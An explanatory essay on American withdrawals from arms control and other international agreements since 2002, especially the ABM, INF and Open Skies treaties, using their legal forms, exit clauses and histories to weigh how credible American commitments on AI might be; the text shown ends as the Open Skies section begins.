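# United States withdrawals from arms control and international agreements, 2002–2025, and what they suggest about American AI commitments

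## What does it mean for the United States to leave an agreement?

If the United States promised to hold back some of its work on artificial intelligence (AI), a rival such as China could look to earlier American promises to judge how long the new one would last. Washington chose to end several of them. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 pact with the Soviet Union that barred both countries from building a nationwide defense against nuclear missiles. In 2018 it left the Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran had limited its nuclear program in return for relief from economic sanctions. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement that abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly unarmed observation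 planes over one another's territory. It also gave notice in 2019 that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined in 2021, and gave notice again in 2025.

These agreements varied in legal standing, and a state can stop honoring an agreement in very different ways.

### Four legal forms

American law classifies promises to foreign governments mainly by who in the United States has approved them. The Constitution sets out a procedure for only one kind, the Article II treaty, which the president makes after two thirds of the senators voting have approved it. The ABM Treaty is an example. According to the Federation of American Scientists' annotated copy, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the Senate approved the treaty on August 3, 1972, President Richard Nixon ratified it on September 30, and it entered into force three days later.

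A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, which both houses of Congress pass by simple majority, sometimes before the president negotiates the agreement and sometimes after. One example is the air services agreement with South Africa that Congress ordered the Reagan administration to end in 1986 as part of sanctions against apartheid. A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's own constitutional powers, without a vote in Congress. Franklin Roosevelt made one in 1933 to settle certain claims with the Soviet Union when he recognized its government.

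*Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018), a legal guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, reports that the great majority of binding American agreements are executive agreements, including those the president makes under the authority of an earlier treaty. Americans reserve the word "treaty" for agreements that went through the Senate, but all of these agreements bind the United States under international law.

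A political commitment, unlike a treaty, is not binding in international law. The Iran deal is the standard example. The Obama and Trump administrations disagreed about nearly everything in it, but both treated it as a nonbinding commitment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal*. Nobody signed it, and its text describes what the parties agreed to do as "voluntary measures". A government can drop such a commitment at any time without breaking international law, though its partners may still impose political consequences.

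These categories are not always clear. The United Nations Security Council endorsed the Iran deal in Resolution 2231, and some observers think this made parts of the deal binding. The Obama administration classed the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement that needed no Senate vote. A *Yale Law Journal* article, *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, argues that Congress had nonetheless implicitly authorized it through years of awareness and support, and that a president therefore cannot withdraw from it without Congress. Usually because someone wants to leave an agreement, lawyers can dispute its legal form long after it is made.

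### Withdrawal, suspension, breach and expiry

Withdrawal, or exit, is a state's announced decision to end its own future obligations under an agreement. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer points out that a departing state is still responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. If a treaty has just two parties, the exit of one ends it for both, which is why the ABM and INF treaties no longer exist. The Paris Agreement and the Open Skies Treaty have more than two parties and continued without the United States.

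A state that suspends a treaty stops performing some or all of its duties without legally ending the treaty. Russia did this in February 2023 with New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia had already halted inspections the previous August, that President Vladimir Putin cited Western support for Ukraine, and that both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits anyway. Without inspectors, neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so. New START also had a fixed term, so its limits expired in February 2026 without any government having to announce an exit.

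Breach means violating an agreement while still a party to it, often in secret. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers breach in Article 60, separately from withdrawal (FCDO, 1980). A serious enough violation, called a material breach, entitles the other parties to suspend or terminate the treaty. They gain no such right when a state withdraws according to the rules.

A single episode can involve several of these acts. The United States accused Russia of a "material breach" of the INF Treaty, in the words of the Department of War (then the Department of Defense), and Russia denied the violation. On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its participation and gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day. The suspension immediately stopped American performance of the treaty, while the notice began a six-month withdrawal period.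 The treaty lapsed on August 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

### What an exit clause contains

Most modern agreements contain a clause on how to leave, and arms control agreements generally use a version called the supreme-interests clause. Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) makes the treaty "of unlimited duration" but lets each party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing party must give the other six months' notice and state what the extraordinary events are. The INF Treaty, as published by the Reagan Library (1987), has the same clause almost word for word.

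The key word in this strict-sounding clause is "decides". As Helfer notes, following the international lawyer Abram Chayes, the withdrawing state alone judges whether events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty and whether they endanger its supreme interests. No court or commission reviews its judgment. The clause does require the state to announce its withdrawal publicly and wait before leaving. President George W. Bush notified Russia and three other former Soviet republics on December 13, 2001, and the United States left the treaty on June 13, 2002, according to the chronology in Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

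Outside arms control and a few other fields, states rarely give reasons for leaving a treaty. A typical notice of withdrawal is a letter of two or three paragraphs that names the treaty and the date without giving a reason. Notice periods and waiting times vary. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that he intended to leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement barred early exit, and the United States could not complete the process until November 2020. The Geneva Conventions normally allow exit after a year, but a state that gives notice while at war remains a party until peace comes and the release of protected persons is complete. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that a state may not leave on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state with such a right must give twelve months' notice.

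### Why states write exits into their promises

An agreement can have no end date and still include an exit clause, which Helfer compares to an insurance policy. Governments negotiate without knowing how technology, rivals or their own voters will change, and a state that can leave a bad agreement risks less by joining it. Other things being equal, more states will therefore join an agreement with an exit clause, and they may accept deeper commitments than they would if ratification were irrevocable.

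An exit clause protects a state that may need to leave, but it makes the agreement less reliable for the other parties. A state has less reason to spend money on complying if a partner may leave tomorrow, and an easy exit tempts governments to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Negotiators therefore need a clause strict enough for the agreement to survive pressure, but not so strict that it keeps states from signing or leaves them inside a treaty they go on to violate.

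Forbidding exit has not reliably kept states in agreements. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, though neither agreement had an exit clause. Helfer reports that these and similar states resumed participation within a few years, which he thinks hints that forbidding exit may not be the best way to secure cooperation.

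For arms control, the most important comparison is between leaving openly and cheating. A government that secretly breaks a treaty continues to benefit from its partners' restraint. If it gives notice instead, its partners can use the notice period to argue, bargain or prepare. It also acts lawfully, so they have no right under the treaty to punish it. Helfer thinks that in many cases a state that follows the procedure and explains itself indirectly shows respect for the rules, particularly since it could often have cheated.

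He makes an exception for exits that a state times so that it benefits from the other side's performance before delivering its own. His example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a country to build civilian nuclear facilities with outside help and then leave on 90 days' notice, after which it is free to use them to make weapons. Drafters can guard against this. Many investment treaties bar withdrawal for the first ten years, and the American model text of 2004 also protects existing investments for ten years after termination. Without such provisions, a notice period helps the other side only to the extent that it can respond before the period ends.

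### The commitment problem

Two states, A and B, have missiles aimed at each other and are deciding whether to scrap them. If both keep their missiles, they pay for an arms race and each gets 1. If both scrap them, each gets 3. If only one scraps them, the armed state gets 4 and the exposed state gets −5. (The numbers are invented; only their order matters at this stage.) A is better off keeping its missiles whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B scraps its missiles and 1 instead of −5 if B keeps them. The same is true for B, so both stay armed and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the Prisoners' Dilemma, which scholars of international relations have long used to study cooperation.

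Now suppose that A's present government sincerely wants to disarm and B knows it. B may still refuse, because A's next government may want something else, and by then B will have scrapped its missiles. This is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want today can fail because one side cannot assure the other that it will still want to keep its promise later. Let *p* be B's estimate of the chance that A stays in. Signing is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to B, and refusing is worth 1, so B should sign only if *p* is above three quarters.

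A notice period reduces what B can lose by signing. If A must announce its exit six months ahead, and B can rebuild in that time, then B's worst outcome is a return to the arms race plus the wasted cost of scrapping, say 0 instead of −5. Signing is now worthwhile if 3*p* is greater than 1, so B can accept a partner it expects to leave more often than not. This assumes that A gives notice. If A could rearm in secret, B's worst outcome would again be −5, so arms control treaties pair exit clauses with verification, which lets parties check that the others are complying.

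Helfer objects that the standard game offers only two moves, cooperate or defect, and so treats open exit as cheating. He cites a 1984 experiment in which John Orbell and colleagues added a third move, letting players leave for a fixed payoff. They expected more of the cooperators to leave, since cooperators earn less than defectors, but more of the defectors left. Orbell and colleagues attributed this to an ethical impulse that kept cooperators in the group. Governments facing a nuclear rival may not feel that impulse, but the result gives reason to doubt that payoffs alone determine exit.

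The *p* in the example measures credibility, which is how far others believe that a state will keep its promise. Durability is how long a commitment stays in force, which is known only once it ends. The ABM Treaty lasted almost thirty years, and American participation in the Iran deal lasted about two. Reputation is what others infer about a state's future conduct from its past conduct. It affects credibility but doesn't determine it, because a rival will also ask how burdensome the promise is to keep now and whether cheating would be detectable. A government with a poor record can make a believable promise if leaving would plainly hurt it, and even a spotless record adds little credibility to a promise that has become very harmful to keep.

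Helfer cites George Downs and Michael Jones, who argue that a state has many reputations, which differ by subject and even by treaty. If that is right, a Chinese negotiator should learn less about an American promise on AI from the two notices of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement than from the end of the ABM Treaty, because that treaty also restrained a military technology in which the United States hoped to get ahead.

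## Why did the United States leave the ABM Treaty, and what followed?

The American and Soviet governments signed the ABM Treaty because they expected missile defenses to make the nuclear arms race worse. Each deterred the other by being able to strike back after an attack. If one built defenses, the other would fear that its retaliation could no longer get through and would build more missiles to compensate. The preamble of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* describes limits on defenses as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms", meaning long-range nuclear weapons.

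Even a thin shield can cause this fear. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two rivals have 2,000 warheads each, and one of them builds 100 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. If the other side fired everything, the interceptors would stop 5 percent of the attack. But if the country with the shield struck first and left its rival only 200 warheads, the interceptors would stop half of the reply. A rival that started with 200 warheads and lost the same nine tenths would have 20 left, and the shield could stop them all. A small nuclear power therefore has more reason than a large one to worry about a small defense.

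### What the treaty limited

The 1972 treaty banned a nationwide defense but let each country defend two places, its capital and one field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one place. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose the missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Both countries also agreed not to develop, test or deploy interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, and not to transfer banned or limited systems to other states. They could build new early-warning radars only at the edge of their territory, facing outward. The State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon that this kept the radars from helping to defend the interior.

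The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the two dissenters thought it immoral to give up a defense that the country could have had. Supporters publicly defended the treaty mainly on grounds of stability, but *Has the United States Abandoned Arms Control?* (Rovner, 2020) describes newer research according to which successive American administrations also used arms control to put the Soviet Union at a technical disadvantage. If that research is right, American aims had changed less than they seemed to when the United States left the treaty in 2002 to pursue a technical lead.

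### The violation at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation of the ABM Treaty for building a huge early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, with its antenna facing across Soviet territory. According to *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) by the arms control historian Michael Krepon, which draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, the defense minister and the General Staff chose the inland site because it was cheaper than a legal one in the far north, where the weather was harsh and there was no infrastructure. They prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev admitted in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty.

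The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to reward the violation. In 1988, American officials said that new nuclear agreements would be impossible until the Soviets tore down the radar, and they considered declaring a "material breach", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. That September, the Senate resolved 81 to 0 that the United States could conclude no further strategic arms agreements until the Soviets corrected their violations, according to Voteview.

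The pressure eventually led the Soviet Union to stop construction in October 1988. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly conceded that the radar station clearly violated the treaty. He told domestic critics that by giving it up "we are saving the ABM treaty", the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Dismantling had begun by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). In 1991 the two governments signed START I, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons.

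The treaty survived a proven Soviet violation that lasted about seven years. When the United States left, it did not accuse Russia of anything in its formal notice. The Responsible Statecraft critique *Washington's real credibility problem* concludes from this case that the United States may withdraw from a treaty even when the other government fully complies.

### The case for leaving and the case against

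By the 1990s the two governments were struggling to agree on which defenses the treaty banned. It restricted defenses against long-range missiles but not shorter-range ones, and one interceptor might be able to stop both. In 1993 a Pentagon review found that testing THAAD, a new system against shorter-range missiles, would break the limits as officials then understood them. Talks on a dividing line stalled, and in January 1995 the United States unilaterally declared THAAD compliant. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, shows that Russia's attitude had also shifted. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global defense with the United States, and the two presidents signed a statement that mentioned possible changes to existing treaties. The two governments later signed an agreement in New York in 1997, but it did not resolve the hardest cases, which were faster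 interceptors and sensors in space.

George W. Bush came to office in 2001 wanting a national missile defense. He argued that the treaty was made for a conflict that had ended, since the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was becoming a partner. In his view, the danger now came from terrorists and from "rogue states" that were acquiring missiles and might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his argument and the diplomatic notes. Bush made this case three months after the attacks of September 11, and the notice to Russia cited the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of long-range missiles as the "extraordinary events" that the exit clause required. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, named North Korea and Iran, and added that the treaty prevented the United States from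 building defenses with its friends.

Senators Carl Levin and Joseph Biden replied that the treaty was not yet blocking any test the program needed. They also cited the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who ranked a long-range missile attack as the least likely threat to the country. Biden doubted that the threats met the supreme-interests standard but, according to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, did not expect this legal point to stop the president. Putin told the *Financial Times* that neither terrorists nor rogue states had long-range missiles or were likely ever to have them. He was wrong about North Korea, and the administration's forecast has held up better than his.

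In *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2021), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the more damaging objection that the United States could have defended itself against North Korea without leaving the treaty. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota, and the country had deployed only 44, in Alaska and California. Acton thinks a North Dakota site would have worked about as well as the existing sites, which work poorly. The American system had hit its target in 11 of 19 tests, none of which involved two or more ICBMs arriving together, and the testers knew in advance what was coming.

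His alternative has a legal difficulty, because Article I banned defending the national territory from any site, including a permitted one. Russia would probably have had to agree to an amendment, and whether it would have done so is the main uncertainty in judging the exit. Putin said that he had been ready to modify the treaty and that the Americans discussed only ways to leave it jointly. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said the United States had made a number of proposals, but he admitted that officials had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way for both countries to withdraw together. On this evidence, the Bush administration did not seriously test whether Russia would accept a limited amendment.

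### From notice to exit

Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, two weeks after the United Nations General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for preserving the treaty. In a statement that Lavrov (2001) passed on to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, Putin called the decision mistaken but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long had the means to overcome missile defenses. He also asked for a binding agreement on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, took this reply as proof that there would be no arms race. But General Anatoly Kvashnin, chief of the Russian General Staff, warned that the exit would free other states to act and could start a new round of the arms race, according to the Acronym Institute's collection of reactions, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13*.

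The withdrawal met little resistance during the notice period. Thirty-one members of the House sued Bush two days before it took effect, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress, but it went ahead on June 13, 2002. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, found that only one senator, Jack Reed, spoke about it on the Senate floor that day, calling it unwarranted. Two days later, officials broke ground at Fort Greely, Alaska, for six interceptor silos, including one spare. The Pentagon described the silos as part of a test program that it could also use in an emergency. The treaty would have allowed Fort Greely purely as a test site, so at first the exit mostly gave the United States the freedom to use the site for actual defense. It also let the Navy test interceptors and radars at sea against long-range targets, and let Washington work with allies on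 missile defense.

Russia said little about the withdrawal. Its defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, said there was no need to retaliate because the American system existed "in virtual space, not in reality" (Bellona 2002). Russia had earlier warned that a unilateral American exit could undo more than 30 other agreements, and in 1991 the Soviet Union had declared that START I depended on the ABM Treaty. Yet Russia remained a party to START I until it expired in December 2009. Putin wanted better relations with the West and did not want to lose his new treaty with Bush.

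### START II and the Moscow Treaty

Russia's one formal response was to declare on June 14 that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin had signed the treaty in 1993 to limit each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and to ban ICBMs that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Strategists considered these missiles especially dangerous in a crisis because they give both sides a reason to fire first. One of them can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, and an enemy can destroy all its warheads with a single hit.

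START II's ban on multiple-warhead ICBMs would have been a real gain, but the treaty never entered into force. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, explains that Russia relied on these missiles more than the United States did and would have had to build many expensive single-warhead ICBMs to keep up. Many Russian politicians disliked the treaty but came to value it as a way of protecting the ABM Treaty. When Russia ratified START II in 2000, it made entry into force depend on American approval of the 1997 agreements on missile defense, which the United States never gave. Russia's June 2002 statement, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), blamed Washington for withholding that approval and for leaving the ABM Treaty. The American withdrawal ended any remaining chance that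 START II would enter into force, but that chance was already small.

The Bush administration did not regret the loss, because it already had a replacement. On May 24, three weeks before the exit, Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, which committed each country to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Woolf (2003) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control* that Russia had wanted a binding treaty with counting and elimination rules like those in START, and a statement that American defenses would not undermine its deterrent. The treaty was binding, but it included neither the rules nor the statement, and it did not limit multiple-warhead missiles. Still, it largely bore out Powell's forecast in the short run. Russia signed it little more than five months after Bush gave notice of leaving the ABM Treaty. Deep cuts suited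 Russia, which could not easily afford its old arsenal.

### Did the exit produce the new Russian and Chinese weapons?

In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including an intercontinental glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and said they were Russia's answer to the end of the ABM Treaty. Each would reach its target by a route American interceptors are not built to cover. Acton largely accepts Putin's explanation. He calls the withdrawal an "epic mistake" and notes that Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the withdrawal took effect.

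That date supports Putin's account less than it seems to. A new long-range weapon rarely goes from an idea to a flight test in two years. Soviet engineers had also worked on such gliders in the 1980s, in response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for defenses partly based in space. The idea for the glider therefore cannot have come from the American exit, though the exit may be why Russia kept paying for it. The older history does support the reasoning behind the treaty, since Soviet engineers began designing a way around a shield when the United States had only announced one.

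In 2001 Putin said Russia could already defeat missile defenses, but in 2018 he presented its new weapons as a necessary reply to them. He had reason to blame Washington for weapons he may have wanted anyway. Still, he could have been sincere both times, because a force that easily beats the defenses of 2001 might not beat those of 2030.

The evidence on China is different. China was never a party to the ABM Treaty or START II, and it responded to the 2001 notice with a mild statement about the importance of arms control. Since then it has put multiple warheads on some of its ICBMs, and in the summer of 2021 it tested a weapon that can carry a glider into orbit. Acton cites the American general then responsible for defending North America, who judged in 2020 that China wanted the missiles it had left after an American first strike to get through American defenses. This is the fear in the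 example of the country with 20 warheads left. But the judgment is one officer's reading of Chinese motives, and a richer China might have expanded its forces even without American missile defenses.

Acton's two main arguments are also in tension. If the treaty would have allowed a defense as good as the present one, 44 interceptors cannot by themselves explain an arms race that the treaty would have prevented. The better explanation is that the exit removed the legal limits on how many interceptors the United States could build and where it could put them, so Russian and Chinese planners had to prepare for whatever it might build in 20 or 30 years. The exit probably added to their reasons for building new weapons, but the evidence does not show how many they would have built without it.

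### American missile defense after the treaty

For two decades after leaving the treaty, the United States built much less missile defense than it was free to build. Its missile defense budget grew through the 1990s, while the treaty was in force, and leveled off in the decade after 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* (2010). Official policy was to defend the homeland against small attacks by states such as North Korea and to deter Russia and China with the threat of retaliation. The preamble to New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive weapons but put no limit on American defenses.

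President Trump changed that policy on January 27, 2025, when he signed an executive order for a much larger missile shield, which his administration later named Golden Dome. The order covers attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries as well as by smaller states, and it calls for interceptors in space. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at about $175 billion and said the system would be working before the end of his term. Article V of the ABM Treaty would have banned even testing the space-based interceptors.

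Powell had given China a very different account. The day before Bush gave notice in 2001, Powell explained the decision to the Chinese foreign minister and ambassador. He said afterward that he hoped they would see it did not threaten their deterrent, because the system would deal with rogue states that might have "a couple of missiles". This accurately described American policy at the time, but the policy was not part of any agreement, so a later president could drop it without giving notice.

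## Why did the United States leave the INF and Open Skies treaties?

Donald Trump accused Russia of breaking both the INF and Open Skies treaties, whereas George W. Bush had not accused Russia of breaking the ABM Treaty when he left it. A rival that intends to keep its promises has less to fear from a country that leaves agreements only when its partner cheats, so it matters whether Trump's accusations were true and were his real reason for leaving.

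### What the INF Treaty banned

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometers. It could reach most NATO countries but not the United States. Some European leaders doubted that an American president would risk an attack on American cities by firing at the Soviet Union to defend Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service, NATO decided in December 1979 to station 108 American ballistic missiles and 464 American cruise missiles in five West European countries, and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts to its target, while a cruise missile flies on wings like a small aircraft. The American missiles began to arrive in 1983, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

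The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, and neither country could produce or flight-test them again. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, including 654 SS-20s, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

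The inspections were the most intrusive that the two countries had yet accepted. Inspectors first visited every declared site, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, to check the other government's figures. They watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also demand inspections at short notice, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end, and could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one former missile factory in the other country. Over 13 years, American teams carried out 851 inspections, and teams from the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

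The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but its inspections stopped on May 31, 2001. After that, each government had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began developing a banned missile a few years later. The old inspections might not have caught it, because the permanent monitors watched the plant that had assembled SS-20s, and a different organization designed the new missile. But without inspections, the two governments had no agreed routine for examining a suspect missile.

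### The dispute over the 9M729

In July 2014 the State Department publicly found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile of banned range. American officials had seen suspicious tests as early as 2008. The Obama administration told Congress about them in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START while the Senate was debating it. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, later testified that officials had needed several years of tests to establish that the missile was ground-launched.

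*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, describes how Russia hid the violation. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile to any distance from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Either test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a missile of banned range that it could fire from a truck.

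Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After the Trump administration published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Russian officials acknowledged it but said it was an upgrade of a permitted missile and had flown less than 480 kilometers at its maximum range. They complained that Washington had produced no evidence. The United States had given Russia the test coordinates and the names of the companies involved, but Coats thought Russia was asking for more to learn how American intelligence had detected the tests. Governments often cannot publish their best proof of a violation when it comes from secret intelligence.

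NATO allies, who had seen more of the evidence than the public, moved slowly toward the American position. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On December 4 NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated the treaty. France and Germany, which both wanted to save the treaty, also concluded that Russia had broken it. More evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August. Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine has an interest in making the accusation, and Russia could have changed the missile after 2019, but the report is hard to reconcile with a maximum range of 480 kilometers.

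Russia made three accusations of its own. One was that the target missiles the Pentagon used to test its defenses were banned missiles under another name. The Pentagon replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages for research and that the targets had never carried warheads. Another was that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. American officials answered that a drone returns to base after releasing its weapons, while a cruise missile destroys itself.

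The third accusation had more substance. In May 2016 a missile defense site in Romania began operating with the MK-41, a launcher that American warships use to fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia said the United States could therefore fire banned missiles from Romania. The State Department replied that the land-based version lacked the software and equipment to do so. The Congressional Research Service found that the treaty's definitions favored the United States but doubted that Russia would be convinced, because the treaty did not require visible differences between the land and ship versions. On August 18, 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an MK-41. It said this launcher was not the same as the one in Romania. The test shows that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, though not that the Romanian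 site had violated the treaty.

### China's place outside the treaty

The INF Treaty restrained only the United States and the successors of the Soviet Union, and both Washington and Moscow came to resent this. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, until recently Russia's defense minister, told the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy the missiles it banned against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed at the United Nations that other countries join, and the United States supported the idea, but no other country did so.

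By 2018 China had a large force of missiles in the banned range. In February 2019 Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, asked China to join talks on intermediate-range missiles, and a senior Chinese official turned her down. That August a journalist asked Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, about an American estimate that 80 to 90 percent of China's missiles were in the banned range. Fu did not dispute the figure (Fu 2019, *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong*). He replied that these missiles could not reach the American homeland, that China kept them on its own territory, and that the United States already had more than enough missiles on ships and aircraft in the region. He also ruled out joint nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow, whose arsenals were far larger.

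Fu called both the Russian violation and China's absence from the treaty "pure pretexts" for an American plan to build missiles. In the same briefing he linked the exit to American departures from the Iran nuclear deal, the Paris Agreement and the ABM Treaty. His remarks show that at least one senior Chinese negotiator treats the exits as a pattern. Beijing had an interest in describing them that way, since the INF Treaty had kept American missiles out of its neighborhood without limiting China's own.

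### From announcement to exit

The Trump administration did not take office determined to leave the INF Treaty. In December 2017, after a review, it said it would keep pressing Russia to comply, begin research, within the treaty's limits, on an American missile, and punish Russian companies that had worked on the 9M729. A senior American diplomat, Thomas Shannon, called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". Congress had meanwhile told the Pentagon to start developing a conventional ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned.

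On October 20, 2018, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty, and said that the United States would have to develop the banned missiles too. On December 4, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States would suspend its obligations and start the six-month notice period unless Russia returned to compliance within 60 days.

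The two governments met in Geneva on January 15, 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the American negotiator, argued that looking at a missile on the ground could not confirm how far it would fly. She was right, but a mutual inspection might have settled the question of the Romanian launchers. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers, but the United States and its NATO allies did not attend.

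The United States gave notice on February 2. In *INF Treaty* (2019), the French Foreign Ministry regretted that matters had reached this point and urged Russia to use the six-month notice period to comply. Russia did not comply, and on August 2 Pompeo said that the Russian missile "jeopardizes U.S. supreme interests" (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal*), the phrase the exit clause required. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2019) accused Washington of deliberately pushing the treaty into crisis with misleading information.

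### What each side built afterwards

After the United States left the INF Treaty, Washington and Moscow no longer had to hide or postpone the missiles it had banned. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said the Pentagon would now "fully pursue" conventional ground-launched missiles, VOA reported. It wanted them mainly for Asia, where the distances are long. In April 2024 the Army took Typhon, a trailer-mounted launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. Three months later Washington and Berlin announced that the United States would start stationing such weapons in Germany in 2026.

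After the INF Treaty ended, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy new intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States did so there. NATO dismissed this moratorium because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin offered to keep that missile out of European Russia if NATO took matching steps, and proposed mutual inspections, but no agreement followed. In November 2024 Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

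On August 4, 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and the Pacific. That December, Belarus announced that Oreshnik missiles had arrived on its territory, and in January 2026 Russia fired another at western Ukraine. Russia's war against Ukraine explains some of this better than the end of the treaty does, since Russia wanted long-range weapons for the war anyway. The treaty would still have made the Oreshnik illegal and kept Typhon out of the Philippines.

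### How Open Skies worked

Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Moscow refused. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989 and extended it to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Their members signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and it entered into force in January 2002. By 2020 its 34 members had flown more than 1,500 missions.

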